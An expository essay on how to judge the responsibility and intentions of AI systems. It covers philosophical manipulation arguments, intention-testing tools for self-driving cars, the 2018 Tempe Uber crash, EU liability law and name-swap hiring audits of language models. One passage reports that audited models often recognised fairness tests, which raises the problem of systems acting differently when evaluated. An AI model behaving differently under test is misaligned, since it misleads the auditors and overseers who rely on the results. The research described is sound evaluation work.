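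Calling design "manipulation" may also suggest that the designer did something wrong, which is a separate issue. *Can we design artificial persons without being manipulative?* (2024) discusses an argument that building artificial people as servants would be unethical because of their designers' manipulative attitude, even if it neither harmed the servants nor reduced their autonomy. Conversely, a designer with good intentions might produce a machine that cannot question its goals.

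### Nobody chooses their genes

One reply is that Ann didn't choose her character either, even though nobody chose it for her. Her genes, parents and teachers made her someone who could fall in love with philosophy. If a robot should be excused because of its origins, Ann should be too.

Hakli and Mäkelä answer that an agent's autonomy depends on the kind of process that shaped it, and that outside influence alone does not remove autonomy. But they say the process need not involve another agent. Evolution gave people an aversion to pain that most of us could never shed and that we did not arrange ourselves. By Mele's definition, that aversion seems to be compelled too. Hakli and Mäkelä need to explain why it leaves us autonomous if a robot's basic goal does not leave the robot autonomous.

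The philosopher Derk Pereboom uses the same comparison to argue that nobody is responsible for anything if determinism is true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument, it has four cases, all of which end in a murder:

- Manipulators stimulate a man's brain from moment to moment and so produce each of his decisions.
- They program him long in advance, and he then lives an apparently normal life until the murder.
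- His community indoctrinates him strictly from early childhood.
- He grows up normally in a deterministic world.

Pereboom says the man meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility in each case. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between one case and the next, so if the man is not responsible in the first, he is not responsible in the last.

Defending the robot by pointing to our genes shows at most that either both the robot and Ann are responsible or neither is. To conclude that the robot is responsible, we need a separate reason to think that Ann is.

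People let an agent's history affect their judgement even when nobody has manipulated the agent. The philosopher Gary Watson described the case of Robert Alton Harris, who callously murdered two boys, and whose own life had consisted almost entirely of abuse, cruelty, youth detention and prison. Many readers feel less sure about blaming Harris once they learn about his past, although it makes him no less callous. Someone with a snapshot theory can say that such a past matters only as evidence of damage that is still present, in which case a good enough examination of Harris would make his biography unnecessary.

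### Accepting that Beth is responsible

Frankfurt rejects premise 2. He holds that if a manipulator gives someone a new character, she is responsible for acting on it as long as she wholeheartedly endorses what she does. Circumstances beyond our control shape us all, and Frankfurt thinks it doesn't matter whether they are natural forces or other people's plans.

Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, supports him with an argument about children. If people ever act freely, there must be a first time. On that occasion they act from a character they had no control over, because any earlier control would have required an earlier free action. So people must be able to act freely from a character they did not choose, and Cyr sees no reason to deny this ability to Beth or to an artificial intelligence with a sufficiently sophisticated mind. He thinks brainwashing reduces Beth's freedom without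 removing it, because freedom comes in degrees, just as a novice at tennis has some control over her serve and an expert has more.

This is easy to accept when Beth only works too hard. Cyr discusses a nastier version, in which Beth has spent years turning herself from a petty and rather cruel teenager into an exceptionally sweet person. One night psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, who trained himself to enjoy torturing animals without guilt. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, finds on reflection that she has no reservations about it, and kills him. On Cyr's view she acts freely, though less freely than Chuck would. Frankfurt's view makes her responsible for the murder, though he can also blame the psychologists. Many people will find it very hard to blame Beth at all, especially if they knew her before the change.

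The comparison with children is also less exact than it looks. Mele describes Mickey, a kind little boy on the verge of being responsible for his actions. If manipulators gave him a little rascal's values overnight and he was unkind to a playmate the next morning, it would seem unfair to blame him. McKenna objects that the values a child starts with are just luck. Mele answers that even a small child has learned from the results of his actions and adjusted his behaviour, so Mickey had a modest influence over the values that the manipulators erased.

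A robot straight from the factory has had no such influence, but Frankfurt would say that it doesn't need any. Anyone who agrees with him can go back to judging machines by their present condition, but must then blame Beth for killing George.

### A history of its own

A robot that has worked in a hospital for five years has had time to learn from its mistakes. Perhaps this gives it a past more like Mickey's, or eventually like Ann's.

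Hakli and Mäkelä say that learning makes no difference. A robot needs some goal before it will do anything, including learn, and in reinforcement learning the programmers supply that goal as a *reward function*, a rule that scores results. Everything the robot learns is a way of scoring higher. Courtenage similarly argues that a machine that rewrites its own code can only evaluate a proposed change by standards from its original design.

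*Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, an undated teaching page from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, has an example that supports them. Ted, a paranoid survivalist, builds a robot that shoots anyone whose face is not on its list of friends. It adds a face whenever Ted opens the door and chats normally with somebody, so the regular postman is safe. When the postman is ill, the robot kills his substitute. The robot has learned from experience, but it would be absurd to blame it and let Ted off, because its learning only changed whom it would shoot.

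This example is convincing because Ted's goal is so narrow. Courtenage allows that a very general design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible. He imagines a robot whose goal is to make people happy by being happy itself, and which has to learn what this involves from the happy people it meets. He doesn't say how general a design would have to be. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, also thinks designed systems generally lack autonomy, but makes an exception for some kinds of design and considers artificial evolution the most promising way to produce a moral agent. According to the Texas page, even artificial evolution wouldn't produce one, because the machine's agency would still derive from whoever directed its evolution.

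Those who appeal to learning have to say what a machine must learn before its past counts as its own. Five years of better route planning is not enough if the robot never had a chance to question why it delivers sheets. They also face Pereboom's objection to historical theories of people, that manipulators could arrange a series of experiences in which someone appears to make her values her own. Companies already do something like this when they choose a machine's training tasks, so even a long and varied education may be part of the design.

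The more that learning makes a robot's actions its own, the harder it may be to blame the robot's makers, a problem Matthias calls the responsibility gap. A company would therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much its product had learned for itself.

### The record has to start earlier

The brainwashers in Mele's story have skills that no one could have, but anyone can make identical agents by copying software. Suppose a hospital trains one robot on its wards for a year, then copies its program and memory into a second robot that arrived that morning. That afternoon, each robot blocks an emergency team.

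The investigator can put both robots through every trial in the corridor and will get the same results from both. In the notation used earlier, if two histories, *h*₁ and *h*₂, produce the same mechanism *f*, then the command *f*(*x*) is the same for every input *x*, so the investigator cannot find an *x* that shows which history a robot had.

Nor can the investigator change the history while holding the mechanism fixed, as she can with a shout or a red hat. To change it she would have to train the robot again. If this produces a different mechanism, she is no longer testing the one that blocked the team. If it produces the same mechanism, the outputs will be the same as before. (Retraining can still be useful for judging the makers, since it might show that the robot would never have learned to freeze if they had penalised it less for collisions.)

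History is an external factor because it lies outside the mechanism, but it is not an input. Black-box assessment can include history only if the record of external factors covers how the mechanism was made, as well as the day of the accident. For the two robots, that means finding out who chose their goals, what training the first one had, who has updated it since, and when the hospital made the copy.

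Inspecting the robots can't replace this record. Both have memory files that describe a year on the wards, but the second robot's file is false if we read it as a record of what that machine did. Mele describes a human version of this case, which he calls a "minuteling". Scientists grow an unconscious cloned body, give it a real person's complete psychology, including matching false memories, and wake it for at most a minute. Mele thinks this is a new person, but doesn't take a side on whether it would be responsible for a decision made in that minute. Someone might reply that with robots the agent is the program, so there is only one agent here and it did spend a year on the wards. The investigator has to decide what counts as the agent before she can say whose history she is looking for.

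She also has to decide how far back to go. Under Pereboom's cases, the inquiry would reach back to conditions that existed before anyone was born, which no hospital could investigate. A workable place to start is the last time somebody set or replaced the goals that led to the harm. For Beth, that is the night the brainwashers came. For the robots, it may be a meeting where somebody at the manufacturer decided how to weigh a collision against a delay.

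## The self-driving car: establishing intention after a crash

An investigator may not have the records she needs to trace a machine's goals back to a meeting at the manufacturer. After a car crash, she may have only the wreckage, some video and the car's log to determine whether the car was trying to hit anyone. Courts regularly decide this about human drivers, whose thoughts they can't inspect either.

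Suppose a driver argues with a cyclist, runs him down a minute later, and says that the low sun blinded him. The court can ask whether the driver had threatened the cyclist, where the sun was, whether he steered towards the bicycle or away from it, and whether he stopped to help. If he had just braked in good time for another cyclist on the same stretch of road, his excuse looks weak. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual standard: a person caused harm on purpose if the facts show that he acted in a way consistent with that purpose. Running someone down is also consistent with being dazzled, so the court has to compare the explanations. Under England's Criminal Justice Act 1967, the jury has to consider all the evidence, and doesn't have to infer that the driver intended the collision just because it was the natural and probable result of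 what he did.

Courts usually punish intended harm more severely than accidental harm. Judson and colleagues quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". They apply this distinction to self-driving cars without claiming that cars have minds. They call today's decision-making programs "fancy toasters" that stand in for whoever controls them, so a finding that a car acted as if it meant to crash would be evidence against its maker or owner. They leave open what a court should do if the company's documents show that nobody there wanted the car to behave that way.

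### Three cars at a junction

In the test case, a simulated car reaches a junction where another car, coming from the left, has right of way. The other car is indicating right, so it looks as if it will turn off without crossing the first car's path. The first car pulls out, the other goes straight on, and they collide.

Three different kinds of car might have done this. A reasonable car would have relied on the indicator, as human drivers often do. An impatient car would have taken no account of the risk. A pathological car, which somebody might build for insurance fraud, would have been looking for an opportunity to crash. Judson and colleagues trained one car of each kind by reinforcement learning, using the same code but different rewards. The impatient car received 2,000 points for finishing its journey and no penalty for a collision. The pathological car received 500 points for a collision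 and 50 for finishing.

All three pulled out. To tell them apart, the investigator starts from the log, which lists the facts as the car perceived them, such as the other car's position and its signal. She then changes some of these facts and asks what the car would have decided. Judson and colleagues suggest two questions:

- Could a different signal from the other car have kept this car waiting?
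- If this car had arrived first, and the other car had not been signalling a turn, would this car have waited?

For a reasonable car, the answers should be yes to the first question and no to the second, because it relies on the signal and goes when its turn comes. For an impatient car, both should be no. For a pathological car, they should be no and yes, because hanging back might tempt the other car to cross in front of it.

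The results Judson and colleagues report use a broader second question. They let both the other car's position and its signal vary, the position over a range, and asked whether the self-driving car would ever have waited.

| Simulated car | Could another signal have kept it waiting? | Could another signal or position have kept it waiting? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | Yes |
| Impatient | No | No |
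| Pathological | No | Yes |

Each car has a different pair of answers, but an innocent car could have the same pair as the pathological one. For example, a fourth car might be careful around anything close to it but unable to read indicators. No signal would have made it wait, but a different position might have. The narrower question would help distinguish the two, because this car would probably have gone if it had arrived first. The investigator can also examine a specific case in which the car waits, because the tool produces one whenever the answer is yes.

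### How much of the program the tool reads

The tool, called soid, first runs the car's program with symbols in place of the values that the investigator has left open. Where the program branches, for instance on whether the other car is within a certain distance, soid follows every branch that those values allow and records the conditions that lead there. This produces a logical formula for everything the program could do in those situations. A *solver*, software that works out whether any values make a formula true, then checks the investigator's question against the program's formula. She can ask whether the car might have waited, meaning in at least one of the situations, or would have waited, meaning in all of them.

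The question about signals involved 3 paths through the program and took about 8 seconds to answer. When the position could also vary, there were 19 paths, and each answer took between two and five minutes.

The investigator asks only about behaviour and doesn't have to read any code, but soid does, so this is inspection. Whether she needs inspection depends on the question. The other car's signal had three settings, so someone with a faithful copy of the self-driving car could try all three on a test track. Nobody could try every position of the other car, but the solver can prove that the impatient car would have pulled out for any position in the range.

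Reading the whole program can also reveal faults outside the part that learned from data. In another example, Judson and colleagues analyse a program that estimates a patient's health risk partly from body mass index. The learned part was correct, and testing it alone would have revealed no fault. But the program expected kilograms and metres and received pounds and inches, so the index was about 700 times too small and the program wrongly put a patient in the low-risk group.

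The same kind of questioning can help divide blame between machines. Suppose a lorry hides a pedestrian from a self-driving car, and a device that manages the junction wrongly warns the car about a cyclist. The car sees the pedestrian too late and hits her. The investigator asks whether the warning made the car brake, and whether a correct warning would have made it brake harder. Much of the fault lies with the device if both answers are yes. If both are no, the false warning made little difference and the fault lies with the car.

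These answers are reliable only if the code and the log are, and someone has to establish that both came from the car that crashed. The 2023 version of soid worked only on programs that don't behave randomly, and it could not yet analyse deep neural networks, which many modern systems use. Soid also has no model of the road, so it can establish that a car would have braked but not that braking would have prevented the crash. In the notation used earlier, it computes the command *f*(*x*) but not the result *g*(*s*, *f*(*x*)).

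### The intention quotient

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, include the road. They measure how close a car came to doing everything it could to cause a collision. Their model lists the possible states of the car, the pedestrian and the road, and gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another. For each state they calculate three probabilities of a collision: the highest that any policy could produce, *P*max, the lowest, *P*min, and the one that the car's actual policy produces, *P*car. From these they define two measures:

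- The *scope of agency* is *P*max − *P*min.
- The *intention quotient* is (*P*car − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min).

Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a crossing. A car trying to hit her would do so with probability 0.9, the most careful car would still hit her with probability 0.1, and the actual car hits her with probability 0.7. The scope is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75. If ice had raised the lowest probability to 0.85, the scope would have been only 0.05, and we could infer very little from the quotient because no driver could have made much difference.

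The scope makes what a machine could have done a matter of degree. It doesn't depend on which machine is driving, a feature McCarthy and Hayes also noticed in their own definition. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) calls the scope simply "agency", but the scope measures influence over an outcome, not the capacity to pursue goals.

A crash unfolds over several moments, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the scope over all of them. They average the quotient too, but give more weight to the moments with more scope. In their tests, they require an average scope of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion. They treat a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention, and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. These thresholds are a choice, and a court might want stricter ones.

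In the test case, a parked truck hides a pedestrian at a crossing on a slippery road, and a car hits her. The quotient is 0.73 but the scope is only 0.18, so the researchers can't conclude anything from the crash alone. They then vary how slippery the road is, how cautious the pedestrian is and whether the truck is there, and keep the variations that still end in a collision. They do this for three cars that were almost impossible to tell apart in the original crash.

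| Car | Situations examined | Scope | Quotient | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.52 | 0.86 | Evidence of intention |
| Second | 100 | 0.64 | 0.53 | Undecided |
| Third | 26 | 0.50 | 0.14 | Evidence against intention |

An investigator using this method needs to know what the car does in every relevant state, but not why. She could in principle find out what it does by running trials, although even this small model had about 120,000 states. She would also need an accurate model of the road and of how pedestrians move.

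Someone also has to choose which policies to compare with the car's. Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because a car that never moved would hardly ever hit anyone. The choice can change the verdict. Suppose we compare the car in the crossing example only with policies that keep up with traffic, and the lowest probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The quotient then falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and the scope falls to 0.4, which is too low for any conclusion.

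### Clumsy or malicious?

The main objection to the quotient is that it can give a clumsy car and a malicious one the same score. Suppose one car is trying to hit pedestrians, while another fails to recognise them and drives on as if the road were empty. If both have a 0.7 probability of hitting the woman on the crossing, both have a quotient of 0.75. Varying the situation will expose the difference if the second car fails only because a truck blocks its view, since it will avoid her once the truck has gone. But this test won't help if the car can't recognise pedestrians anywhere. Cano Córdoba and colleagues accept that they don't know what the car believes, and that an agent who intends a result must believe its actions will help bring it about. This is partly why they claim only incomplete evidence of intention.

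Even complete knowledge of a car's behaviour would not be enough to establish its intention. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a goal and a *planner*, which turns the goal into a policy with whatever skill or bias the agent has. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the goal and the planner. Any goal is consistent with the policy, because we can always suppose a planner that ignores the goal and produces the observed behaviour.

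That part of the proof is trivial, and the natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help. Let *R* be the goal of hitting pedestrians and *p* a planner that is good at achieving goals. Now define a reversed planner, −*p*, which does for any goal what *p* would do for the opposite goal. If we give −*p* the goal of avoiding pedestrians, −*R*, we get

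−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*).

The first car wants to hit people and is good at it. The second wants to avoid them and is as bad at it as possible. They behave identically in every situation, so no trial could tell them apart. The second car's description is only slightly longer than the first's, because it adds just two minus signs.

This weakens McCarthy's comparison between ascribing beliefs and solving a cryptogram. Fifty wins at chess are evidence against a wish to lose only if we assume that the computer is reasonably good at getting what it wants.

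Armstrong and Mindermann define simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, a length that depends on the programming language. They also argue, less formally, that a sensible account of human goals and biases is more complicated than various silly ones. Their result concerns what we can learn from behaviour, and inspecting the program can tell us more. If an engineer finds that a program scores each possible action and takes the highest-scoring one, a reversed planner is no longer a serious alternative explanation. The pathological car's reward file would show 500 points for a collision.

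Courts can judge people's intentions because they make assumptions about people. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and argue that people must share some, since they often agree about one another's aims and mistakes. A court assumes that a licensed driver can see a cyclist in daylight, knows what a car does to a human body, and would normally prefer not to kill anyone. It also knows how drivers tend to fail, for example by looking at a phone. Without these assumptions, steering towards the cyclist would not be evidence of anything. Such assumptions can mislead us even about people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The assumptions are far less reliable for self-driving cars, which can fail in ways that no sober driver would.

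### Why the Tempe car did not brake

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car with an operator behind the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States.

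The car had plenty of room to stop. The trade site Smart Cities Dive reports that it detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter account of the crash, gives its speed shortly before impact as 40 miles per hour, or about 18 metres per second. At that speed, it would have been roughly 100 metres away when it detected her. Braking at 7 metres per second every second, a reasonable rate on a dry road, it would have needed about 23 metres to stop. We would expect a human driver who saw someone that early and kept going to explain why.

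Investigators found the explanation in the car's internal records. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the system kept changing its classification of Herzberg and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. According to *Blind Spot*, the system restarted its tracking with each change, so it did not detect that she was moving into the car's lane. The broadcaster KPBS (2019) reported that the system never recognised her as a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

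With 1.5 seconds left, the system planned to steer around her as if she were a stationary object, but then it identified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan. By 1.2 seconds before impact it had registered an emergency, but Uber's developers had disabled its emergency braking and steering because these were known to behave erratically. The car began to slow gradually, and the system alerted the operator a second later. At 1.2 seconds the car was about 21 metres away, so full braking at the rate assumed above would have cut its speed at impact to about 10 miles per hour.

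Someone who had seen only the road and the car's movements could not have told which of these or several other explanations was right. The sensors might have missed Herzberg altogether, the brakes might have failed, or somebody might have built a pathological car. If we had calculated an intention quotient, it might well have been high. Trials with a dummy and a bicycle could have shown that the car often failed to brake for people away from crosswalks, but not that its tracking kept restarting. The system's records also helped because they gave its classifications in terms people could understand. A single neural network that turned camera images directly into steering commands might have left no such record.

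The internal records explain the car's behaviour, but other evidence concerns the people responsible for it. Fortune (2019) reported that the operator was watching a video, that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months earlier, and that the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan. Uber also told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This comparison changes the car's mechanism rather than its input or output. If the company's own claim is right, a safer program was possible, and a court could ask why Uber had not built it before testing on public roads.

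Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, treat the car's log and video as its "account" of what it did. They find it harder to say who should receive that account, and suggest Uber, the operator or a regulator, among others.

### When the claimant can't see inside

A federal investigator can obtain a company's logs, but an injured person who sues usually starts without them. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is meant to make this easier. It replaces product liability rules from 1985 and, according to the legal news site Mondaq, applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026.

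Under the directive, according to the legal publisher Chambers, the claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the harm or was even careless. A car that drives badly and a car that aims to do harm can both be defective, so the court doesn't need to separate goals from competence.

Proving a defect in complicated software can still be very hard from outside. Under Article 9 of the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can have the court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes under Article 10 that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that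 a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

Suppose a self-driving car sold in 2027 hits a man pushing a bicycle across a well-lit road. His lawyers have a video in which the car doesn't slow down. They rent a car of the same model, send a dummy with a bicycle across a test track ten times, and the car fails to brake in six of the runs. They don't know why, but they probably have enough evidence to make the claim plausible and to ask for the logs. If the manufacturer hands over the logs, experts can look for the kind of fault that investigators found in Tempe.

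The manufacturer might prefer to keep its files private and accept the presumption. The man could then receive compensation without anyone outside the company learning why the car didn't brake.

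## The hiring test: one audit for recruiters and software

Someone who fails to get a job interview usually has even less evidence than the man with the bicycle. She knows what she sent and that she was rejected, but she can't see the other applications. If she asks the recruiter whether her name counted against her, she can't check the reply. Social scientists worked around this problem long before software began reading applications. They send employers applications that have different names but match in everything that ought to matter, then compare the responses.

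This audit is a black-box assessment that changes the input, and it comes close to a legal test. Phenomenal World (2019) quotes an American court's view that the central question in any employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race and everything else equal.

### One résumé, two names

In the best-known audit of this kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs in Boston and Chicago. Using résumés avoided two problems with the earlier method of sending pairs of people to interviews. The people in a pair were never exactly alike, and they knew what the study was about.

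Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for names that suggested race in Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in Chicago what race they associated with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black names in the records but didn't strike many people that way. They usually sent each employer four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one.

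They sent 4,870 résumés in all. Those with White names led to a call or email about an interview 9.65% of the time, and those with Black names 6.45% of the time. A White name helped about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black names, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

Because names were assigned at random, the quality of the résumés can't plausibly explain the gap. But the results don't show which employers discriminated. For 1,103 of the advertisements, no applicant got a call. Of the other employers, 111 favoured the White applicants, 46 favoured the Black applicants and 63 treated them equally. If names had made no difference, we would expect about as many employers to favour each group. The imbalance is strong evidence that some of the 111 discriminated. But each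 employer saw four different résumés, so one who called only Emily may have preferred her work history.

### Asking the same decision-maker again

We can't settle this by showing one recruiter the same résumé under both names, because she would remember the first, as the hospital porter would. With software, an investigator can submit both versions without the first affecting the second, and repeat this with thousands of other applications.

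Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on fourteen language models. They made four pairs of fictitious candidates for each of about 6,000 real American job advertisements, 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in a pair differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and one distinctively White. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

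The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, approved applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of these results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap.

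| Model | Gap in favour of White names (points) | Yes only to the White name | Yes only to the Black name | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |

GPT-5.4-mini looks fair on average because its differences nearly cancelled out, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 7.4% of pairs, more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did. An applicant it rejected might still have got an interview under another name. Perhaps particular names affected its answers for reasons unrelated to race, or perhaps its answers vary a little from one run to the next. An investigator could separate these explanations by submitting the same application twice under one name, and then under two different White names.

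Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger than the 1.6 percentage points that an audit of 108 large American companies found among human recruiters. The two gaps are hard to compare because the model said yes to 91% of candidates, so a White name raised the chance of an interview by only about 2%, compared with 50% in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study. But the model rejected candidates with Black names about a quarter more often than those with White names, and that difference matters more if most applicants get through.

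Another audit, Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), found much less difference between groups. It sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models judged job applications, loan applications and emergency patients by rating them, answering yes or no, or ranking them four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions between Black and White names was 0.2 points, well within the range of chance.

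To check whether their audit could detect a bias, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in some of the rankings. Their method measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but it couldn't reliably detect those of 0.10 or less. The two audits don't necessarily conflict. Both included the model Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by about one point in Gao and colleagues' test. Vohra and Ravikiran pooled five models and used only twelve basic profiles in each field, so they could easily have missed a small gap in one model.

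They also found that a candidate's place in the list affected the ranking about as much as any trait implied by the name. Candidates listed first moved up by 0.11 of a place on average. When the four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equal every time, but they also did so when only a hobby differed, so this kind of test can't reveal a preference. The models also usually identified it as a fairness test, which raises the separate problem of systems that behave differently when tested. An employer that wants to know whether its software is fair therefore has to test it with the instructions and format it uses in practice.

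### Why the name mattered, and who answers for it

Suppose a model repeatedly accepts a résumé with the name Emily and rejects the same résumé with the name Lakisha. Its decisions then depend on the name. A difference in experience can't explain them, because both résumés list the same experience. With enough pairs, we can also estimate how often this happens and which group the model favours. We can establish all this without knowing anything about the model's weights.

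We still don't know why the name mattered. Bertrand and Mullainathan considered whether employers were prejudiced or took race as a sign of lower productivity. If employers had doubted Black applicants' skills, we might expect better credentials to reassure them, but stronger résumés did little for those applicants. The gap was also much the same across occupations and industries. They concluded that existing economic theories of discrimination did not explain all their findings well.

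Gao and colleagues suggest that the early model may have reproduced patterns in its training text, and that developers may then have trained later models in ways that favoured minority candidates, before moving closer to neutrality. This explanation fits the results, but the audit only compares finished products, which differ in many other ways. A developer could test the explanation directly by running the same audit on one model before and after that later training.

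Records of intermediate steps can also help. Some hiring systems first have a language model summarise each résumé and then judge the summary. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) studied such summaries and traces the influence of names mainly to how the summaries evaluate the candidate, rather than to the facts they take from the résumé. An investigator who found this in a company's system would know which step to repair. She would still need further evidence to know whether anyone had intended the effect, as was the case with the self-driving car.

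The audit also doesn't show who is responsible for the result. It may be that one company trained the model, another wrote the instructions that turn it into a hiring tool, and the employer chose how many applicants it rejects. The investigator can keep the model fixed and change the instructions, as with the hospital robot's prompt. If the gap appears only under the hiring tool's instructions, the company that wrote them should explain it. In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't establish that the claims are true.

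When software recommends candidates and a recruiter decides, it makes sense to audit the two together. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with the help of simulated AI systems that favored candidates of one race. Even when the AI was moderately biased, people followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. An employer may say that the software only advises, but if changing the name on a résumé changes the recommendation and the recruiter follows it, her review hasn't protected the applicant from the software's bias.

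An audit that finds no bias can still have missed some, because names are only one way an application can reveal who sent it. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites a report that an internal Amazon recruiting tool learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". An audit that changed only first names would have missed this, because the rest of each résumé would have stayed the same. Averages can also hide bias. *Linguistic Triggers* reports a study of more than 360,000 résumés in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. An audit that combined men and women might have found almost no racial difference.

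### Can we change race and nothing else?

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that these audits don't measure the effect of race alone "because there is no such thing to measure." She rejects the usual account, in which the researcher isolates that effect by changing the applicant's race and keeping everything else the same.

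Kohler-Hausmann starts from the view that society created racial categories through a long history that included slavery, colonisation and segregation. On this view, we cannot switch a person's race and leave the rest of the person unchanged, as we could with freckles. Race also affects what other features mean to people. Suppose both résumés list a high school diploma. Segregation and neglect left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools, so an employer may read the same diploma differently under a different name. The researcher could give both applicants a diploma from a mostly White school, but that might suggest something unusual about the Black applicant. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that no way of presenting the credentials is neutral.

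She still thinks audits can provide evidence of discrimination, because most of us already believe employers ought to treat applicants with these credentials alike, whatever their race. Her example of a man and a woman who apply for jobs in identical skirts shows why this belief matters. If the man gets fewer offers, whether we call that sex discrimination depends on what we think employers may expect people to wear.

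The philosopher Naftali Weinberger, in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023), answers that the audit changes a *signal* of race and never needed to change anyone's race. The researcher replaces the name with one the applicant might plausibly have had if she had been White. Weinberger compares this to testing whether authenticity affects the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but we can list a genuine painting as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The value people place on authenticity is a social fact, and this test can still detect its effect on the price.

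Weinberger accepts that such a test can't explain what race is or why racial discrimination is especially wrong. But he doubts we could do without it, because a claim of racial discrimination would be much weaker if the employer would have treated the person the same way had she been of another race.

His reply works well for investigating a single decision, and Kohler-Hausmann could accept much of it. Both accept that the audit can provide evidence of discrimination and that we need social knowledge to interpret the results. Suppose a program rejected everyone whose surname had an odd number of letters. The same kind of audit would expose the rule, but we would call the rule absurd rather than racist, unless it happened to exclude one group more than another.

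Others describe the audit as changing the employer's *perception* of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view and examine whether the effect it defines is discrimination. Weinberger's version is easier to apply to software, because we can change a name without deciding whether a language model perceives anything.

The audit works only if the name is a good signal. Names can also suggest social class, a problem that *AgentFairBench* (2026) acknowledges in its own tests of AI agents. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this by comparing callbacks with the education of the mothers who chose each name, and found little connection. But researchers can't assume that a model associates the same things with a name as people in Chicago did in 2001. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study with 14.8 million prompts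 in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on models' responses, and both the size and the direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue. Investigators should therefore try several cues, and those who test only names should limit their conclusions to names.

### Is it unfair to ask more of software?

Recruiters rarely have to explain how they judge candidates, yet many people want laws that require software to do so. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) suspect a double standard. They argue that human decisions are often opaque too, and that people may demand too much of algorithms because they overestimate how much they can learn about human decisions. We usually accept a reason such as "she has never managed staff" without asking what happened in the recruiter's brain. Zerilli and colleagues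 think algorithms should give the same kind of explanation, which they connect with Dennett's intentional stance, rather than describe their internal machinery.

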